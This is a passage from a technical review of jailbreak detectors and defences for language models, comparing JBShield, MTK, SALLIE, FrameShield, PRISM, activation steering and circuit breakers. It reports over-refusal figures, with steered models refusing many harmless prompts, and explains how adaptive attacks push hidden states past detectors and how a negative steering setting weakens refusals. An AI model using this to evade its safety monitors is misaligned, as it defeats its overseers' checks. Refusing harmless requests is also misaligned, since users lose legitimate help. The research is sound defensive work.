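| Model | Accuracy on AutoDAN jailbreaks | Harmless versions wrongly flagged |
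|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 692 of 850 (81%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.97 | 79 of 850 (9%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.99 | 686 of 850 (81%) |
| Llama2-7B | 0.98 | 23 of 850 (3%) |
| Llama3-8B | 0.97 | 57 of 850 (7%) |

For Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Vicuna-7B, this is the paper's best evidence that the toxicity direction detects something about the request. Changing the request while keeping the same wrapper changed the verdict in more than 90% of cases. For Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, the detector mostly reacted to the wrapper. The main results don't show this difference, and Vicuna-13B even has the highest average accuracy of the five models.

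An operator might still want to know when a user pastes in a known jailbreak template, whatever the request. But a detector for templates alone would be a nuisance to anyone writing innocent role-play. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and leave it to future work.

The same doubt applies to Zulu and Base64, where JBShield scored above 0.9 throughout. The benign test prompts came from Alpaca, which is overwhelmingly in English, so a detector could do well by flagging everything in Zulu. Testing JBShield on harmless questions in Zulu would show whether it does this.

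Alpaca is also a poor substitute for prompts from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four other detectors that use model internals, on four of JBShield's five models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset much like Alpaca, then tested it on real user prompts. A linear probe on hidden states flagged 12% to 20% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat. Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead brought false alarms back to about 5% but lowered detection. The probe's average detection rate across attack families fell from 95% to 71% on Llama2-7B and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna-7B.

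At a false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although some had AUROCs above 0.95. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test JBShield, whose jailbreak examples would probably help it detect familiar attacks. But JBShield also sets its thresholds on curated prompts, and choosing them by Youden's J does not hold the false positive rate to a chosen level, so there is little reason to expect its false alarms to stay low on real traffic.

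### Independent re-tests

Two other research groups have tested JBShield, both while presenting their own detectors. Derya and Sunar confirmed part of the original result on Llama3-8B, where standard GCG suffixes did not get past the detector. They also generated new suffixes designed to weaken the model's refusals, without taking JBShield into account. They tested 95 to 99 of these suffixes in each of five set-ups. In every set-up, JBShield's test for the toxicity direction was positive for at least 92% of the suffixes, and its test for the jailbreak direction was positive for all of them. Between 1% and 6% both escaped detection and produced a harmful answer. These attacks closely resemble GCG, for which the detector had been calibrated, so the result is more a replication on new prompts than a test of unfamiliar attacks. JBShield did much worse when the attacker optimised against the detector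 itself.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) gave this approach a harder test, with no adaptive attacker. They started from PAIR jailbreaks and used GPT-4.1 to vary the goal and the framing separately. In one framing, for example, the user is a consultant for a film script, who asks in one prompt how a character could cheat in online exams and in another how a character could protect creative work from piracy. A detector that reacts only to the film-script framing will classify both prompts the same way and get one of them wrong.

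On this dataset, JBShield's accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.75 across eight models, and its F1 from 0.62 to 0.76. Its accuracy was highest on Llama3-8B, and was 0.60 and 0.63 on the two Vicuna models. Farzam and colleagues also ran JBShield on the original PAIR jailbreaks with three Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues had not tried. Its accuracy was 0.83 on Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 on Qwen3-4B, so the method transfers to other model families. On the new dataset, its accuracy on the same three models was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.70.

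Some of the lost accuracy may come from the labels. One prompt that Farzam and colleagues classify as benign requests a novel chapter with step-by-step strategies for recruiting people into a cult, and a detector could reasonably flag it. The best version of their own detector scored higher, from 0.74 to 0.94, but they had trained part of it on this dataset, which gave it an advantage. JBShield's drop on the Qwen models doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is consistent with the AutoDAN test, in which JBShield often failed to distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one once both had the same wrapping.

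## Detectors that use more than one fixed direction

Each of JBShield's two tests uses one vector at one layer. The layers at which a jailbreak looks harmful vary with the attack and the model, so a layer that works for one set of prompts may fail on another. A fixed direction also leaves an attacker many ways to avoid detection, because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can move in 4,095 other dimensions without changing its projection onto that direction.

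Using more layers doesn't solve the second problem by itself. HiddenDetect, for example, compares the last token's hidden state with a fixed refusal vector at several layers. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed manifold trajectory kinetics, found that HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. When they also optimised the suffixes to lower HiddenDetect's score, it caught 4% on Llama2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B. Several detectors from 2026 therefore change what they measure as well as where they measure it.

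### Comparing a prompt with stored examples

Manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) has no harm direction at all. It stores the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, it takes the last token's hidden state at each layer, sorts the 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from it, and finds the ten nearest benign ones. It then averages their positions in the sorted list:

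$$r_l = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{position}_l(b_j)$$

If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts come first and ten benign ones follow, it is 45.5. A model with 32 layers produces 32 of these averages.

An isolation forest turns the averages into one anomaly score. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random points, and unusual examples tend to end up alone after a few splits. The researchers fit it to benign prompts and set the threshold to flag a chosen share of them, usually 5%.

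MTK is based on the idea that the prompts closest to a jailbreak change from layer to layer. In the paper's plots, AutoDAN prompts were closer to harmful prompts at around layers 16 to 20, then drifted towards benign ones after about layer 22. But an isolation forest ignores the order of its inputs, so shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would make no systematic difference. MTK therefore detects unusual values at particular layers rather than the path from one layer to the next. Using only the deeper half of the layers worked nearly as well as using all of them.

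Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten attacks against four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The benign test prompts came from ToxicChat and from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The average AUROC was 0.940, and the lowest was 0.835, for SAA on Vicuna-7B. MTK detected 93% of GCG prompts at a false positive rate of 5% and 74% at 1%, but only 19% at 0.1%.

These results probably overstate the method's performance a little. Some of the stored harmful prompts came from AdvBench, as did the requests behind the attacks. The stored benign prompts included 200 from OR-Bench, which helps explain why MTK flagged only 2% of that collection. When the researchers gave seven other detectors OR-Bench prompts as training data, false alarms on such prompts fell for all seven, although detection also fell for six. The default prompt bank size, 800 prompts of each kind, was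 also the one that scored best on the test attacks. On three attacks against Llama2-7B, the average AUROC was 0.938 at that size, compared with 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind and 0.906 with 1,600.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still fail completely at the chosen threshold. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.938 for SAA on Llama3-8B, yet Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts on that model. Both figures could be correct. If every SAA prompt scored above 93.8% of benign prompts and below the rest, the AUROC would be 0.938, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts would catch no SAA prompts. The SAA prompts are near-duplicates, so they could easily have nearly identical scores.

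Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, use stored examples more directly. Their detector covers text and images, and looks for prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. A prompt injection is an instruction, often planted in a document or image, that tries to override the instructions of the application using the model. At each layer, SALLIE finds the $k$ stored examples closest in cosine to the new input and calculates the fraction that are malicious. It then averages these fractions over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

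$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{malicious neighbours at layer } l}{k}$$

With five neighbours at each of three layers, an input that has four malicious neighbours at the first layer, two at the second and three at the third gets fractions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 and a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector would let the input through.

SALLIE needs about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, far more than MTK. Azov and colleagues tested it on about 1,060 benign and 1,560 malicious inputs, using three small models that accept images. The best F1 was 0.87, with Phi-3.5. That version caught all 646 image attacks but flagged 11% of benign images, and it missed 39% of the text "jailbreaks", which were undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT. GPT-4.1-Mini, asked to judge the same inputs without access to any hidden states, had an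 F1 of 0.93.

SALLIE's performance also varied sharply between sources of attacks. With Gemma-3, it detected 99% of the image injections from one benchmark, VPI-Bench, but none of the 140 from another, Astra. With Phi-3.5, it detected all 140 Astra images. The researchers had made these images themselves by typesetting text prompts in a layout absent from the training data.

More tuning didn't always help. Azov and colleagues chose every threshold to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs, yet the Phi-3.5 detector with all its settings tuned flagged 11% of benign test images. The extra tuning had overfitted the validation images. When they used settings shared between models and tuned only the threshold, the detector flagged no benign test images and still caught 630 of the 646 image attacks. Tuning only the threshold also raised F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98 for Gemma-4, a model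 they had not used to choose the shared settings, but it made the results worse for SmolVLM2.

### A separate test at every layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, keep the idea of a direction but fit one at each layer. They also start with the hidden states of all the tokens, not just the last. For one layer, the data form a three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor, indexed by prompt, token position and hidden dimension. They approximate it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

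$$X_{n,t,d} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r(n)\,b_r(t)\,c_r(d)$$

Here $a_r(n)$ measures how strongly pattern $r$ appears in prompt $n$, while $b_r$ and $c_r$ describe how that pattern is spread over the token positions and hidden dimensions. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers per layer, which a small classifier uses to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis decompose each layer separately, so the tensor does not link one layer to the next.

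For a new prompt, they replace the decomposition with a projection, $z = W^{\top}x$, where $x$ is the layer's feature vector. The classifier then estimates the probability of a jailbreak as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b) = \sigma\big((Ww)\cdot x + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that converts a score to a probability. The second form shows that this is a linear probe with the direction $Ww$. The decomposition limits which directions the probe can use, but each layer still has one fixed direction.

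Kadali and Papalexakis tried the method on eight models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. F1 was high for all eight and rose in the early layers. They interpret this early rise as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after reading the prompt. It could equally come from differences in style or length, since their jailbreaks are mostly persona instructions and attempts to cancel the safety rules. They left optimised attacks such as GCG and PAIR for future work.

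Their intervention skips any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeds 0.7, leaving out that layer's contribution and continuing with the next. The researchers tested this on 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts. They used an "abliterated" version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had its refusal behaviour removed, so that the model's own refusals could not account for the result.

| What the model skips | Jailbreaks blocked | Benign prompts answered normally |
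|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Attention only | 61 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

"Blocked" covers any reply that was not a harmful answer, including repetitive, truncated or incoherent text. An abliterated model has little tendency to refuse, so many of the 78 blocked replies may be broken output. Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked before the intervention, or what happens after skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers. Without those comparisons, the experiment shows that the probes can be used to decide when to disrupt the model, but not that jailbreaks work through the skipped layers.

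The test jailbreaks also came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, though the researchers kept the two sets separate. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked set up a persona and repeated its rules throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that an attack can also escape detection by spreading its influence over many layers without crossing the threshold at any of them.

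### Separating the goal from the framing

JBShield often flagged harmless requests inside jailbreak templates because it could not distinguish the request from the template around it. Farzam and colleagues try to separate the two in the hidden state, calling the request the goal and its presentation the framing.

Two harmless prompts from their dataset illustrate the difference. Both ask how to stop people pirating creative work:

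- One casts the model as a consultant for a film script and asks how a character protects films, books or music from unauthorised copying.
- The other casts the model as a content creator in a documentary drama and asks for a forum post with advice for fellow creators.

When prompts have the same goal but different framing, a module called ReDAct should give them similar goal vectors and different framing vectors. It consists of two small neural networks that each produce one of these vectors from the same hidden state, without changing the language model.

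Training uses pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing. For a pair that shares a goal, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j^{-}/\tau}}$$

where $s^{+}$ is the similarity between their goal vectors, each $s_j^{-}$ is the similarity to a prompt with another goal, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose there is one such other prompt. If $s^{+}$ is 0.9 and $s^{-}$ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.02, but if both are 0.9 it is 0.69. The same loss applies to framing vectors. Two further terms discourage overlap between the goal and framing vectors and require that the original hidden state can be rebuilt from them.

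The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It measures how that vector differs from those of about 1,200 benign prompts, rescaled so that typical variation is the same size in every direction. It then drops the directions that account for 80% of the benign variation and sums the squares of the remaining components. If the rescaled difference were $(0.5, 1, 2, 1)$ and the first two directions covered the 80%, the score would be $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile expected for benign prompts.

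If goal and framing were perfectly separated, a film-script prompt about cheating in exams and one about preventing piracy would have the same framing vector, and FrameShield would classify them the same way. Its success on prompts like these must therefore depend partly on information about the goal that remains in the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap between goal and framing, arguing that detection may need it.

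The framing vectors also vary considerably with the goal. In Llama3-8B, the framing accounts for 22% of their variation and the goal for 18%. For Mistral-7B, the paper gives two sets of figures, 23% for framing and 19% for the goal in one, and 25% and 26% in the other. The second set would mean that the vectors don't usefully separate framing from goal.

When FrameShield used each model's last layer, its accuracy on Farzam and colleagues' own dataset ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 across eight models. Using 250 labelled prompts to help choose the layer gave the higher scores already compared with JBShield's. When the researchers tested the version with the chosen layer on goal categories absent from its benign reference set, accuracy fell on five of the eight models, with the largest drops from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B. They argue that a detector based on framing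 should generalise naturally to new goals, but these drops are what one would expect if the framing vector still depends on the goal.

### Harmless words, dangerous actions

Some requests are dangerous even though neither their goal nor their framing looks harmful. For example, a robot told to put a metal fork in the microwave could start a fire. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) calls this a "physical jailbreak". A jailbreak usually disguises a request that the model would otherwise refuse, but nothing is disguised here. The paper's contrasting term, "textual jailbreak", includes openly harmful instructions such as "ignite the curtain".

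They first tested whether textual and physical danger share a direction. In four Qwen2.5 models, the mean difference between textually dangerous and safe instructions was 49 to 68 degrees from the same difference for physically dangerous instructions. They also trained a separate probe for each kind of danger, and in the smallest model the probes' directions were 76 degrees apart.

An angle that large can arise by chance when researchers fit probes to a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions. So Wang and colleagues split the dangerous instructions at random into groups of the same sizes and trained two new probes. The angle averaged 60 degrees across the random splits and never reached 76 degrees. This suggests that the two original sets of instructions do differ in the model's hidden states, but the difference could reflect topic and wording as well as the kind of danger.

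Their detector, PRISM, is a single logistic regression trained on both textual and physical danger at one layer. It has only one fixed direction, but training can choose one that works for both kinds of danger. Using all the layer's dimensions helped more than combining the two danger directions. In the smallest model, on 600 household tasks from SafeAgentBench, a threshold on the textual direction alone made 163 errors, a threshold on the physical direction alone made 159, and a boundary using both made 148. PRISM was 86.2% to 87.7% accurate across the four models, or about 74 to 83 errors. It flagged 11.7% to 13.7% of safe tasks and caught around 80% of the physically dangerous ones.

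A classifier based only on word frequencies was 79.8% accurate on the same tasks, so vocabulary may account for much of that score. To remove this cue, Wang and colleagues built a second test of 10,000 instructions that combine objects and places so that neither alone predicts danger. For example, a fork is safe in a drawer and soup is safe in a microwave, but a fork is not safe in a microwave. The word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.497 on this set, no better than guessing.

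PRISM's AUROC was 0.718 when the test contained only combinations of object and place that were absent from training. With labels that had the same balanced structure but no physical meaning, it was 0.398, so the structure of the test doesn't explain the result. On a fixed sample of 2,000 instructions, PRISM's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on dangerous instructions, was 0.671. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored between 0.538 and 0.577 when asked directly whether the instructions were safe. The hidden states therefore contain some information about physical danger that the models' answers don't reliably reflect. However, a balanced accuracy of 0.671 is far too low for a robot's main safeguard.

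### Data, cost and unfamiliar attacks

These detectors solve different tasks on different benchmarks, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Their requirements are easier to compare.

| Detector | Labelled data | Extra work per prompt | Test on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts, no jailbreaks | Distances to 1,600 prompts at every layer | New attack types |
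| Tensor factors | Benign prompts and jailbreaks | A small projection and classifier at every layer | New prompts from the same collection |
| FrameShield | 6,269 prompts with known goals and framings | A small neural network at one layer | New categories of goal |
| SALLIE | About 65,000 benign and malicious inputs | A search through the stored examples at several layers | New sources of attacks |
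| PRISM | Safe and dangerous instructions | One dot product at one layer | New combinations of object and place |

All five can use hidden states that the protected model computes anyway. Computing MTK's distances then takes about 210 million multiplications, roughly 3% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. SALLIE is slower because it searches a much larger collection of stored examples, which occupies 3 to 11 gigabytes. The search takes 43 to 420 milliseconds for text and 0.3 to 1.7 seconds for images, depending on the model. FrameShield takes little compute to run, but training it for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about four hours per layer on an H100, a high-end data-centre chip.

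The tests differ in what they count as "unfamiliar". MTK was given no examples of the attacks it was tested on, while the tensor method was given jailbreaks from the same collection as its test examples. MTK's kind of test would be most useful to a company worried about a newly invented attack, and FrameShield's would be more useful to one expanding into a new subject area.

There is less evidence on adaptive attacks. Kadali and Papalexakis used no optimised attacks, and the results for FrameShield, SALLIE and PRISM described above come from fixed sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK adaptively by adding a penalty for detection to GCG's usual objective. An attacker can't follow the gradient of a rank, because a small change in a hidden state usually leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged, so they used three substitutes. These pulled the prompt's hidden states towards all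 the stored benign prompts, towards the nearest one, or towards the benign prompts and away from the harmful ones.

Across these attacks on Llama2-7B, MTK still caught 85% of the prompts on average. The researchers estimate that at most 19% both escaped detection and produced a harmful answer, compared with 48% to 78% for four other detectors under their own adaptive attacks. The 19% comes from the worst case, in which 75% of prompts succeeded and MTK missed 25%. The researchers multiplied these two rates, which assumes that they are independent. Without that assumption, the true overlap could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

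An attacker can also shift MTK's ranks. In the attack setting that put the most weight on pulling prompts towards all the benign examples, MTK caught only 29% of the prompts, although just 21% still worked as jailbreaks. A more direct attack would optimise a smooth approximation of the ranks, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

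## Strengthening the toxicity direction and weakening the jailbreak direction

When JBShield flags a prompt, it changes the model's hidden states by adding the toxicity direction at one layer and subtracting the jailbreak direction at another. It doesn't alter the model's weights, and the model still writes its own reply. Zhang and colleagues want a safe answer that addresses the request, which a stock refusal can't give.

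### Moving a flagged prompt

At the toxicity layer $l_t$ and the jailbreak layer $l_j$, the two changes are

$$\hat H^{l_t} = H^{l_t} + \delta_t v_t, \qquad \hat H^{l_j} = H^{l_j} - \delta_j v_j$$

Here $H$ holds the hidden states of all the tokens at that layer, so every token gets the same push, although the directions come from last tokens only. The size of each push is the gap between two class averages, measured along the direction:

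$$\delta_t = (m_h - m_b)\cdot v_t, \qquad \delta_j = (m_j - m_h)\cdot v_j$$

where $m_b$, $m_h$ and $m_j$ are the average hidden states of the benign, harmful and jailbreak calibration prompts at the layer in question.

In the two-dimensional example, these averages are $(1, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1.5)$. If we treat both layers as one, $\delta_t$ is 2 and the first step adds $(0, 2)$. $\delta_j$ is about 2.06, and the second step subtracts $(2, -0.5)$. The jailbreak that the detector flagged earlier, at $(2.8, 1.4)$, therefore moves as follows:

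$$(2.8,\ 1.4) \to (2.8,\ 3.4) \to (0.8,\ 3.9)$$

The jailbreak prompt ends up almost twice as far along the toxicity axis as the average harmful prompt. It already had most of a harmful prompt's toxicity, and the first step added the full difference in toxicity between benign and harmful prompts. The second step, subtracting the jailbreak direction, added another 0.5 because that direction points slightly away from toxicity. Subtraction alone would have moved the prompt to $(0.8, 1.9)$, close to the plain harmful prompts that the model already refuses.

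In a real model, the layers between the two steps transform the hidden states, so the result is less exact. The push also has a fixed size, so it can't adapt as the strength of each concept changes during text generation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest an adaptive version as future work.

Pushing the hidden states too far could make them unlike any that occurred in training, and the reply could become repetitive or incoherent. Attack success rates would not reveal this, because a garbled reply counts as a successful defence. Pushing along a harm direction may also help only up to a point. Gao, Geng and colleagues found in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* that jailbreaks shift harmful activations outside a "safety boundary", beyond which models become less sensitive to harmful information. A defence that pushes too far could conceivably cross such a boundary too,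 though their finding concerns attacks.

### Attack success with and without each step

Zhang and colleagues tested the steering on the same nine attacks and five models, with 50 prompts for most combinations. They generated new prompts against the defended model for GCG, SAA, AutoDAN, PAIR and DrAttack, and reused existing prompts for the other four attacks.

The JBShield paper reports that average attack success fell from 61% to 2%, although the individual results average 2.6%. The table shows average attack success for each model, including for versions of JBShield that use only one of the two steps.

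| Model | No defence | Both steps | Only subtract jailbreak | Only add toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 69% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64% | under 1% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama2-7B | 44% | under 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | under 1% | 6% | 3% |

This is a large improvement, and JBShield's advantage over other defences was greatest on Mistral-7B. The best alternative there, which puts examples of refusals in the prompt, left attack success at 56%. On Vicuna-13B, a defence that changes how the model chooses its next token kept attack success to 2%, nearly as low as JBShield did. Where no attacks succeeded against JBShield, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, because each result comes from only 50 attacks.

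Both steps help on average. Attack success across all five models is 12% without the toxicity step and 13% without the jailbreak step. The two Llama models do fairly well with either step alone, but Mistral-7B needs both.

In a few cases, though, using one step alone worked better than using both. GCG succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B with both steps, but 20% with either one alone. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 18% of the time with both steps, 4% with subtraction only and never with addition only. The difference between nine successes in 50 attempts and none is unlikely to be chance, although differences between runs of the attack could contribute. The two steps together may also push the hidden states too far. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help show how much of the benefit comes from the directions themselves.

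Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive versions of AutoDAN, GCG and LLM-Fuzzer, an attack that mutates human-written jailbreak templates. They changed each attack's objective so that it also weakened the toxicity direction and strengthened the jailbreak direction. The average success rates were 3.6% for AutoDAN, 4.0% for GCG and 0.4% for LLM-Fuzzer. The paper's text gives 0.4% for AutoDAN, but its table lists 18% for Vicuna-7B and zero for the other four models, which averages 3.6%.

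These adaptive attacks were probably weak. On Mistral-7B, the adaptive GCG attack succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GCG. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 0% and 18%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. Derya and Sunar later achieved up to 30.7% success against the steering on Llama3-8B, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 0% for all three adaptive attacks.

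### Steering inherits the detector's errors

JBShield steers the model only after the detector has responded to a prompt, so a jailbreak that the detector misses gets no protection. Suppose the detector misses a share $m$ of attacks, these attacks succeed at rate $a$ without a defence, and steering fails on a share $s$ of the attacks it does catch. If the missed attacks are as effective as the rest, overall attack success is

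$$m a + (1-m)s$$

Without a defence, 56% of handwritten jailbreaks worked on Mistral-7B. The detector missed at most about 16% of these prompts, so misses would account for about 9 percentage points of attack success, but the observed rate with the defence was 24%. Steering must therefore have failed on roughly 18% of the prompts that the detector caught, though this estimate is rough because there were only 50 test prompts. A stock refusal to every detected prompt would have stopped the attacks that succeeded despite steering.

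A false alarm can make the model refuse a harmless request. If a jailbreak template has the same effect on a harmless request as on a harmful one, the harmless request's hidden state becomes $(1, 0) + (2, -0.5) = (3, -0.5)$. If the detector wrongly flags this prompt, the two steps move its hidden state to $(1, 2)$, the average for plain harmful prompts, and the model will probably refuse. This could happen often on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, where the detector flagged most harmless requests in AutoDAN templates.

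The effect of steering depends on what triggers each step. Zhang and colleagues describe JBShield as steering a prompt when it is flagged, which requires both tests to be positive. Derya and Sunar describe each test as triggering its own step. In that case, if the detector correctly found the same request non-toxic, JBShield would only subtract the jailbreak direction. This would return the prompt to $(1, 0)$, the benign average, and the user would probably get an answer. But JBShield would also push an ordinary prompt towards refusal if it wrongly triggered only the toxicity test, whereas requiring both tests would leave that prompt unchanged.

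Zhang and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across academic subjects, to measure how much ability the model lost, and found a loss of under 2%. The loss is small mostly because the detector rarely flags exam questions. If it flagged one question in 50 and steering ruined all of those answers, the score would still fall by at most two percentage points. Since jailbreaks are rare in real traffic, most of the prompts that JBShield steers could be harmless. A better test would be to steer harmless prompts deliberately and count how many still get a useful answer.

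Other defences triggered by a detector also depend on that detector, including the layer-skipping method that Kadali and Papalexakis tested. Conditional activation steering (CAST), for example, adds a refusal direction only when a prompt's hidden states match a chosen pattern. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that CAST barely helped two of three models against jailbreaks. The share of attacks that failed rose only from 41% to 42% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 34% on Gemma-2-9B. The paper attributes this to CAST's trigger, which separates plain harmful prompts from benign ones but misses jailbreaks that resemble benign prompts.

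### Matching the strength to the prompt

AdaSteer replaces the yes-or-no trigger with a push whose size depends on the prompt. It uses two directions. The refusal direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses. The other, which Zhao and colleagues call the "harmfulness direction", runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to benign prompts that it answers, so a higher value actually means less harm. Every prompt gets a position on each direction, $p_r$ and $p_c$, measured from the average harmful prompt that the model answers. The change to its hidden states is

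$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r p_r + b_r, \quad \lambda_c = w_c p_c + b_c$$

The first term pushes towards refusal and the second towards compliance. To fit the first line, with parameters $w_r$ and $b_r$, the researchers take harmful prompts that the model answers and measure how strong a push each one needs before the model refuses. They fit the second line the same way, using harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, and then adjust both lines on a validation set that includes a few jailbreaks. By the paper's formula, $v_c$ is a multiple of the refusal direction, so the two terms combine into one push along that direction, and the jailbreak direction only affects the size of the push.

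That second measurement is necessary because ordinary prompts can score lower than jailbreaks on the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful GCG attacks had an average $p_r$ of −26, while ordinary prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark averaged −51. A rule based on $p_r$ alone would push the ordinary prompts harder towards refusal. On the other direction, GCG prompts averaged −17 and ordinary prompts averaged +6, so AdaSteer pushed the ordinary prompts much harder towards compliance.

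Across seven attacks, AdaSteer raised the share of attempts that failed from 41% to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 86% for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose to 92%. The paper reports 38% for that model without a defence, but the seven individual scores average 45%. With AdaSteer, the three models still answered 91% to 98% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Zhao and colleagues removed the push towards compliance, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 74% of these prompts, down from 98%, while protection against attacks hardly changed.

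Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, leave the strength to the operator:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(d \odot k)$$

where $d$ is the main direction of variation among benign and harmful prompts. The mask $k$ keeps the 5% of dimensions in which $d$ is largest and sets the rest to zero, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions only about 205 numbers change. The operator can adjust $\alpha$ while the service is running, but every prompt gets the same push. As $\alpha$ rises, the model blocks more attacks and its answers to ordinary prompts get worse. Steering all the dimensions makes the answers worse still. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the model's refusals, so anyone who controls the setting can turn the defence into an attack.

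At the chosen settings, the share of attacks that failed rose from 69% to 99% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 63% to 78% on Llama-3.1-8B. Shen and colleagues tested nine models. Their results for two unrelated models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, are identical apart from one decimal place, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The method did less well in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used different attacks. In those tests, 42% of attacks on Gemma-2-9B failed, compared with 78% in Shen and colleagues' results.

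Varying the strength of the push makes the defence less dependent on a single threshold, but the defence still depends on measuring the prompt correctly. If an attacker can make a jailbreak look harmless on AdaSteer's second direction, the method will push the model towards compliance.

### Circuit breakers: training the model instead

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes on each prompt. An influential method from 2024 changes the weights instead, so it needs no detector at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the hidden states behind harmful text no longer worked as before. They call the technique representation rerouting. It combines two losses:

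$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The first loss applies to harmful text and is zero once the new hidden state is at a right angle to the original. The second applies to ordinary conversations and penalises any change to the hidden state. Training starts with more weight on the first loss and ends with the two weighted equally.

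The harmful examples focus mainly on replies. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the users' requests and kept only the harmful answers, so that training would act on the model's states after an attack has got past the refusal. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so a defence aimed at the answer doesn't need examples of every attack.

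Average attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. On a version of Mistral-7B trained against GCG, average attack success was still 31.7%, and that model's conversation score was noticeably worse. PAIR remained the strongest attack on the rerouted Mistral, with a success rate of 23.3%.

Later results were less favourable. Shen and colleagues found that 77% of attacks failed against the rerouted Llama-3-8B, compared with 69% against the original, although they used different attacks and a different judging method from the earlier tests. Derya and Sunar note that other researchers later attacked both released models with 100% success.

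### Over-refusal and lost ability

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering affects harmless prompts that resemble an attack. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. From each request they generated 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reuse its dangerous words. A request for ways to hide a weapon might become a question about how museums store old weapons.

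The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. AlphaSteer is a method that learns its steering under a constraint meant to preserve ordinary behaviour.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31% | 97% | – |
| Refusal direction on every prompt | 88% | 48% | −6.2 |
| CAST | 82% | 71% | −0.1 |
| AdaSteer | 89% | 65% | −5.8 |
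| AlphaSteer | 88% | 74% | −2.5 |

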